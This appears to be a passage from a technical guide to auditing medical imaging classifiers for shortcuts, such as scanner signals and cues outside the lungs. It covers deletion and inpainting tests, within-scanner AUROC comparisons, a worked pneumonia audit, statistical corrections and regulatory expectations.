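A change in output after removing scanner content doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. The classifier may be using that content to cancel noise, like the uninformative third feature in the ROAR example. Such a feature is called a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two features. Translated into an X-ray, pneumonia makes the lungs brighter, but exposure brightens or darkens the whole film:

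lungs = 100 + disease + exposure

background = 100 + exposure

Disease is +10 for patients with pneumonia and −10 for healthy ones, and exposure is +20 or −20, equally often in both groups. The classifier subtracts the background from the lungs and reports pneumonia if the result is positive. The auditor deletes the background by replacing it with its average value, 100.

| Patient | Exposure | Lungs | Background | Score on the whole image | Score with the background deleted |
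|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +20 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy | +20 | 110 | 120 | −10 | 10 |
| Pneumonia | −20 | 90 | 80 | 10 | −10 |
| Healthy | −20 | 70 | 80 | −10 | −30 |

Deleting the background lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% and AUROC from 1 to 0.75. But the background alone has an AUROC of 0.5, because both of its values are equally common in patients with and without pneumonia. The classifier was, reasonably, using it to correct for exposure. Wilming and colleagues show that pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, assigns importance to this kind of feature, known as a suppressor, whenever its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative feature.

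Training a new network on the background alone helps distinguish the two cases. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests a suppressor, while a high one means the background could serve as a shortcut. A suppressor can still cause errors at another hospital. If a new machine makes the background black (pixel value 0), this classifier will diagnose everyone with pneumonia.

### Comparing patients within one scanner, then across scanners

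The most useful check for a diffuse shortcut leaves the images unaltered. As with the earlier matching by age, sex and projection, the auditor calculates the AUROC using only pairs of diseased and healthy patients from the same scanner. Recognising the scanner can't improve this within-scanner AUROC. Pritha and colleagues used a version of it for four ordered stages of fibrosis. The auditor then pairs diseased patients from one scanner with healthy patients from the other, in both directions. Suppose the ward and clinic scanners each have 100 patients, with disease in 80% and 20% of them. The table gives AUROCs for three invented classifiers:

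| Classifier relies on | All pairs | Same scanner | Diseased ward, healthy clinic | Diseased clinic, healthy ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The scanner | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The usual AUROC can't distinguish the first two classifiers, and the within-scanner AUROC can't distinguish the first from the third. The gap between the last two columns identifies all three. In the suppressor example, this gap would be zero even if the two scanners used different exposures, because the classifier corrects for exposure.

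*DDxBasis* (2026) applies this test to a chest X-ray classifier. For the X-ray's projection, the gap was 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242), so the classifier's ranking depended heavily on projection. For rotation of the film, the gap was 0.046, just under the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. When they filled the black corners that rotation leaves, the gap was 0.051, so the corners were not its cause.

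A gap doesn't always indicate a shortcut. Patients on a ward scanner may have more advanced disease, and those labelled healthy may have other illnesses that look similar. Either difference would produce a gap even in a classifier that uses only pathology. Matching patients by age and severity reduces this problem.

Scanner records can also be too vague to define the groups. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that PadChest lists only the manufacturer, but processing may vary between devices from the same company. Soliman found CT reconstructions that looked different but carried the same label, "STANDARD". Four measurements of noise, sharpness and texture distinguished reconstructions with an AUROC of about 0.95 on patients' scans. An auditor could use similar measurements to divide images into groups.

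The final step is to train on all scanners but one and test on the one left out. In the liver study, a neural network and a model based on handcrafted features had similar within-scanner scores (0.750 and 0.723) when training included images from every scanner. On scanners left out of training, they scored 0.646 and 0.561. Unfamiliar images can lower performance even when a model uses no shortcut, so a drop like this shows that the model transfers poorly but not why.

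An AUROC well below 0.5 on the new scanner is more informative, because it suggests that a cue's association with the disease has reversed. On one of three scanners, Pritha and colleagues' handcrafted-feature model had an AUROC for cirrhosis of 0.726 when that scanner's images were in the training data and 0.171 when they were not. They traced the difference to a software error that had cropped the liver out of 115 of the 460 examinations and set most of the features for those examinations to zero. On the other two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the model could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. None of the 22 affected patients on the held-out scanner had cirrhosis.

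The researchers calculated both AUROCs within a single scanner, so the within-scanner check alone would not have revealed the error. The model was trained on affected images from the third scanner, so it could learn that zeros meant something different there. After the researchers corrected the cropping, the AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.519.

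## Combining the tests and reporting an audit

Every test has blind spots, as the comparison within each scanner did in the liver study, so an audit needs several tests. It also needs a fixed order, because an auditor who has already seen the results can choose the methods that suit them. The steps are:

1. Write down the suspected cues, such as a side marker, a chest drain or one scanner's noise, and every place where signs of the disease could appear.
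2. Fix the masks, at least two replacements, the main comparison and the limits that will decide it, before running the classifier on any test images.
3. Run the controls. These are equal areas of other tissue, the masks alone, the patient records alone, and a planted artefact that the tests ought to detect.
4. Run the tests on the existing classifier, and on retrained networks if the audit also covers the dataset.
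5. Repeat the main tests on images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

The second step matters because the choice of replacement fill changed which saliency method ranked first in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues. An auditor who chose the fill after seeing the results could have chosen which method ranked first. The controls come before the tests because a failed control, such as a planted marker that the tests miss, changes what a test result means.

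### A worked pneumonia audit

Suppose a hospital has a pneumonia classifier trained on its own X-rays, and an auditor suspects that it uses something outside the lungs. The test set has one X-ray from each of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. The auditor sets three limits in advance:

- Inpainting areas outside the lungs may lower the AUROC by at most 0.03.
- The masks alone may score at most 0.60.
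- The classifier counts as relying on the surroundings if, with the lungs inpainted, it beats the patient records by at least 0.05.

These are the invented results:

| Test | AUROC | What the result makes unlikely | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.92 | The classifier is guessing | Whether it reads the disease |
| Lungs inpainted | 0.85 | It relies on the lungs alone | Whether the fill left traces of pneumonia |
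| Equal areas elsewhere inpainted | 0.90 | Inpainting badly disrupts the classifier | Whether those areas held a cue it can do without |
| New network trained without the lungs | 0.84 | Only the lungs hold information about the diagnosis | Whether the existing classifier uses the same information |
| Masks alone | 0.55 | The lung outlines explain the 0.84 | Whether they contribute a little |
| Age, sex and projection | 0.70 | These facts explain all of the 0.85 | The effect of weight, severity and other unrecorded traits |
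| Full images, new hospital | 0.71 | The classifier works equally well elsewhere | Whether the cause is a shortcut, different patients or different labels |

The controls pass. The auditor has to assemble a control area as large as the lungs from the shoulders, neck, abdomen and edges of the film. Inpainting this area lowers the score by 0.02. The masks score 0.55, just above the range of about 0.46 to 0.54 expected from guessing with this many patients, so the outlines probably hold a little information but not enough to matter.

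Inpainting the lungs lowers the classifier's score by 0.05 more than inpainting an equal area elsewhere, so the classifier uses the lungs. But it still scores 0.85 without them, which is 0.15 above the score from the patient records and well past the limit. Unless the fill left signs of pneumonia behind, much of the classifier's ability to rank these patients comes from outside the lungs.

The auditor can test that exception with the second replacement, by filling the lungs with a flat value and training another network. The fill removes every lung pixel but leaves the outlines fully visible. Since the outlines alone score only 0.55, a result near 0.84 would mean that the information lies outside the lungs. It would not prove that the existing classifier uses that information, although that classifier's score of 0.85 makes this the most likely explanation.

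The 0.90 doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on the surroundings. Covering a cue outside the lungs lowers performance only slightly if the classifier can use the lungs instead, and the cue may also lie in a part of the background that the control didn't cover.

The new hospital's AUROC of 0.71 needs the most cautious interpretation. If it comes from 600 patients, 60 of them with pneumonia, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.79. The fall from 0.92 is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The auditor should inpaint the lungs in the new hospital's images as well. If the AUROC drops to about 0.50, the classifier's remaining performance there depends on the lungs. If it stays near 0.70, little of what the classifier learned may carry over to the new hospital except clues to age and projection.

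The auditor can report that the classifier probably relies heavily on information outside the lungs at its own hospital, that age, sex and projection don't fully account for this, and that performance is poor at one other hospital. The audit hasn't identified the cue, so the next step is to remove and insert the suspected objects one at a time.

### The same audit with two numbers changed

Now suppose the classifier scores 0.60 instead of 0.85 with the lungs inpainted, and 0.90 instead of 0.71 at the new hospital, with everything else the same.

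The verdict is now the opposite, because inpainting the lungs lowers the score by 0.32, compared with 0.02 for equal areas elsewhere. The classifier therefore relies mainly on the lungs. Its score without them is lower than a classifier could reach from age, sex and projection. The new network's score of 0.84 still shows that the dataset contains a usable shortcut, but this classifier makes little use of it. The hospital could reasonably keep the classifier and repeat the audit whenever the vendor retrains it, because the next version might learn the shortcut.

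Changing only one of the numbers gives yet another verdict. With 0.60 and 0.71, the classifier relies on the lungs, but the features it uses there don't transfer. Scanner noise inside the lungs or a different mix of patients could be responsible. With 0.85 and 0.90, the classifier relies on surroundings that are equally informative at both hospitals, such as the projection or the tubes attached to very ill patients. An auditor who looked only at the new hospital's AUROC would have approved this classifier.

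### What combinations of results allow

The table covers common patterns, including several in which the tests seem to disagree.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The existing classifier fails without the region, the control does little, and a retrained network fails too | The classifier relies on the region, and the dataset offers little elsewhere | Compare patients within one scanner, in case the region carries a scanner signal |
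| The existing classifier fails without the region, but a retrained network does well | The dataset has a shortcut that this classifier hardly uses, or the mask disrupted the classifier | Control masks and a second replacement |
| The existing classifier does well without the region, but a retrained network fails | The retraining went wrong or had too few images, or the two tests used different fills | Repeat the training with the same fill |
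| The control costs as much as removing the region | The mask is doing the damage, or the control area holds a cue | Move the control and change the fill |
| The masks alone score as well as the retrained network | The outline may explain the retrained network's result | One fixed box for every patient |
| Two replacements give opposite answers | One leaves evidence behind, or one distorts the image | Count errors on masked healthy images and inspect the fills |
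| Removing a marker changes nothing, but inserting it flips decisions | The classifier has a backup cue, or the inserted marker is unfamiliar | Remove both cues, then insert an unrelated object |
| The heatmap marks the lungs and has a good deletion score, but the classifier does well without the lungs | It uses both the lungs and the surroundings, or the heatmap covers unrepresentative patients | Run both tests on the same patients |
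| The tests at home are reassuring, but the new hospital's AUROC is poor | A diffuse scanner signal, different patients or different labels | Image the same patients on two devices |
| The tests at home suggest a shortcut, but the new hospital's AUROC is good | Both hospitals share the shortcut, or the cue is real disease outside the outline | Test patients in whom the cue and the disease don't occur together |

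### Patient-level splits and repeated training

The rule that no patient appears in both the training and test images also applies to the networks that outline the lungs and fill them in. A fill network trained on a test patient's other X-rays may reproduce details of that patient.

Randomly splitting a dataset by patient can leave rare diseases unevenly distributed between the parts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria generated 50 splits by patient and kept the one in which the frequencies of the 14 findings were most similar in both parts. This is legitimate because they chose the split by the frequency of the findings, not by the classifier's results.

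An auditor can test a finished classifier without repeated training, but a test that retrains the network needs more than one run, because another random seed might give an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.86 instead of 0.84. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) trained a lung-nodule classifier 15 times, with three seeds for each of five folds. The AUROC's standard deviation over the runs was between 0.034 and 0.051, depending on the configuration. Some of that spread comes from testing on different patients in each fold, so it overstates the variation due to training. An audit can measure that variation better by keeping the test patients fixed and changing only the seed.

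The 0.85 and the 0.84 in the worked audit come from different networks, so the auditor shouldn't average them or treat one as a replication of the other.

A study can also have too few repeated runs to support a claim of no difference. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared ResNet-50 on whole X-rays and on loosely masked ones, and a paired t-test over five splits found no significant difference. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that loose masking doesn't materially change performance. But with five pairs, the average difference has to exceed 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach significance. A confidence interval would be more useful because it shows how large a loss would still be consistent with the data.

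### Comparing two AUROCs on the same patients

The 0.90 and the 0.85 in the worked audit come from the same patients, so their errors are correlated. The DeLong test takes this into account:

1. For each patient with pneumonia, calculate the share of healthy patients who have a lower output.
2. For each healthy patient, calculate the share of patients with pneumonia who have a higher output.
3. Do this for both versions of the images, and subtract one version's shares from the other's.
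4. Find the standard deviation of these differences among the n₁ diseased patients (s₁) and among the n₀ healthy ones (s₀).

The standard error of the difference in AUROC is then

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

If s₁ is 0.15 and s₀ is 0.08, the standard error with 200 diseased and 800 healthy patients is 0.011. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.05 is then about 0.03 to 0.07. Treating the two AUROCs as coming from separate groups of patients would give an interval of about 0.005 to 0.095, which barely excludes zero.

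The DeLong test in this form assumes one image per patient. When patients have several images, the auditor can use a paired bootstrap, which resamples whole patients and calculates both AUROCs on each resample. To compare the existing classifier with retrained networks, the auditor can pick one of the training runs at random in each resample, so that the confidence interval includes variation between patients and between training runs.

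### Testing many cues and many diagnoses

An audit of five cues and four diagnoses involves 20 tests. If the classifier used none of the cues and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

The Holm correction controls this risk. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose five cues have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The first two are below their limits of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third exceeds its limit of 0.0167, so the audit establishes reliance on only two cues, although four p-values are below 0.05.

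The three cues that fail can be cleared only if the whole confidence interval for each cue's effect lies within limits set in advance, such as an AUROC change of 0.02 in either direction.

Unplanned comparisons are worth reporting if the report labels them as unplanned. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a chest X-ray study, states which of its paired comparisons it had not specified beforehand. It also tested whether hiding telltale words in radiology reports stopped a model from getting the diagnosis from them, but a large advantage remained. It concludes only that those masks failed, leaving open whether others could work. An auditor who tries and fails to remove a shortcut should likewise report only that the method tried did not work.

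That study also shows that patient records can be a strong baseline. In an analysis that counted uncertain labels as negative, the written reason for the examination gave an average AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.651 for a single X-ray.

### The November 2026 external validation study

Many hospitals would find it easier to look at a heatmap beside each diagnosis than to run an audit. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps could warn of individual errors. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on the NIH X-rays, then tested both on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray.

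They scored each map by its enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's total inside the chest region / share of the image that the chest region covers

A uniform map scores 1. If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total, the enrichment is 1.6.

Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false, so there were plenty of errors to detect. At NIH, ranking DenseNet-121's positive findings by enrichment separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. Ranking them by the distance between the model's output and its threshold, a simple measure of confidence, gave an AUROC of 0.646.

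The main test added enrichment to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at NIH. Enrichment never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011 for either model at any site. This is a much stronger negative result than a non-significant p-value, because the confidence intervals exclude any larger gain. Recalibrating on local labels still didn't help with false positives. It sometimes improved the detection of missed findings at the outside sites, by up to 0.052, but a hospital would first need a set of correctly labelled local cases.

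For DenseNet-121, the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed between hospitals. Predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at NIH, after allowing for confidence, but more often right in Hanoi. The detector calibrated at NIH therefore adjusted in the wrong direction in Hanoi, and adding enrichment lowered its AUROC by 0.023. Much of the reversal probably reflects which findings the model reported at each site, because enrichment was close to useless for predicting correctness within individual findings at both.

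The study tested whether individual maps were plausible. Its results are evidence against trusting a diagnosis just because its heatmap falls on the chest. The heatmaps of false positives usually fall on the chest too, since misleading signs of disease can also appear there. The study didn't delete the highlighted pixels to see whether the model depended on them, so it isn't evidence against deletion tests.

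In the same study, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, although its AUROC at Stanford was 0.83. The model still ranked patients well, but almost no patients with oedema scored above the threshold set at NIH. The audit's last step, the outside check, should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, as well as AUROC.

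### What the report should state

Reporting has been poor. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review by Durak and colleagues, cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 179 used a method to explain the model, and only one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score the importance of individual features. They describe it as a proposal and not a standard agreed by the field. Adapted to a deletion test, their items ask for:

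- the model, its training data and the exact output under study, such as a probability or a logit
- the unit of deletion, and any smoothing, clipping or change of sign in the map
- the replacement, or the set of images it came from
- what "absent" means in the test, such as blank, blurred or typical tissue
- the order of deletion and the number of steps or samples
- the mathematical guarantees that the saliency method does and doesn't offer
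- random seeds, approximation error and uncertainty
- whether the map changes when the researcher randomises the model's weights or the training labels
- one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known weaknesses that apply in this setting

The list should also include the score for a random order, which is missing from one of their own examples, an image classifier with an insertion score of 0.74.

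The checklist covers heatmaps, so an audit of a classifier or dataset needs further items:

- how the auditor divided the patients, and which patients trained the outlining and fill networks
- the region of interest, its margin and who checked the outlines
- the limits set in advance, with dates, and every departure from the plan
- the result of every control and every replacement, including those that failed
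- AUROCs within and between scanners, sites and projections
- results on outside data, at the threshold in clinical use
- whether each conclusion is about a heatmap, the existing classifier or the dataset

### Whether regulators ask for deletion tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance for developers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recognises that models can rely on artefacts, for example when all the diseased cases come from one instrument or have a ruler in the picture. It recommends test data from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that developers fix their statistical plan in advance, correct for multiple comparisons, break results down by site and equipment, and account for repeated images of one patient. It warns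 that explanation displays can significantly mislead users, and asks developers to test them.

The draft's sections on data management and validation don't call for deletion tests. Their closest suggestion is that developers may need to consider how an image classifier responds to shifts, rotations, changes in lighting and random noise. A developer could still submit a region test as evidence that a device doesn't depend on a confounder.

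The guidance is not binding. FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which contains documents it intends to publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*).

The EU's AI Act classes many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, and the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed this. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postponed the high-risk obligations for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. From then, developers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover performance and limitations.

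The joint principles on machine learning and transparency from the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators are also non-binding. Durak and colleagues find that regulators ask for transparency but don't necessarily require a particular method of explanation. A hospital that wants a deletion test will therefore probably have to request it from the vendor or run it itself.
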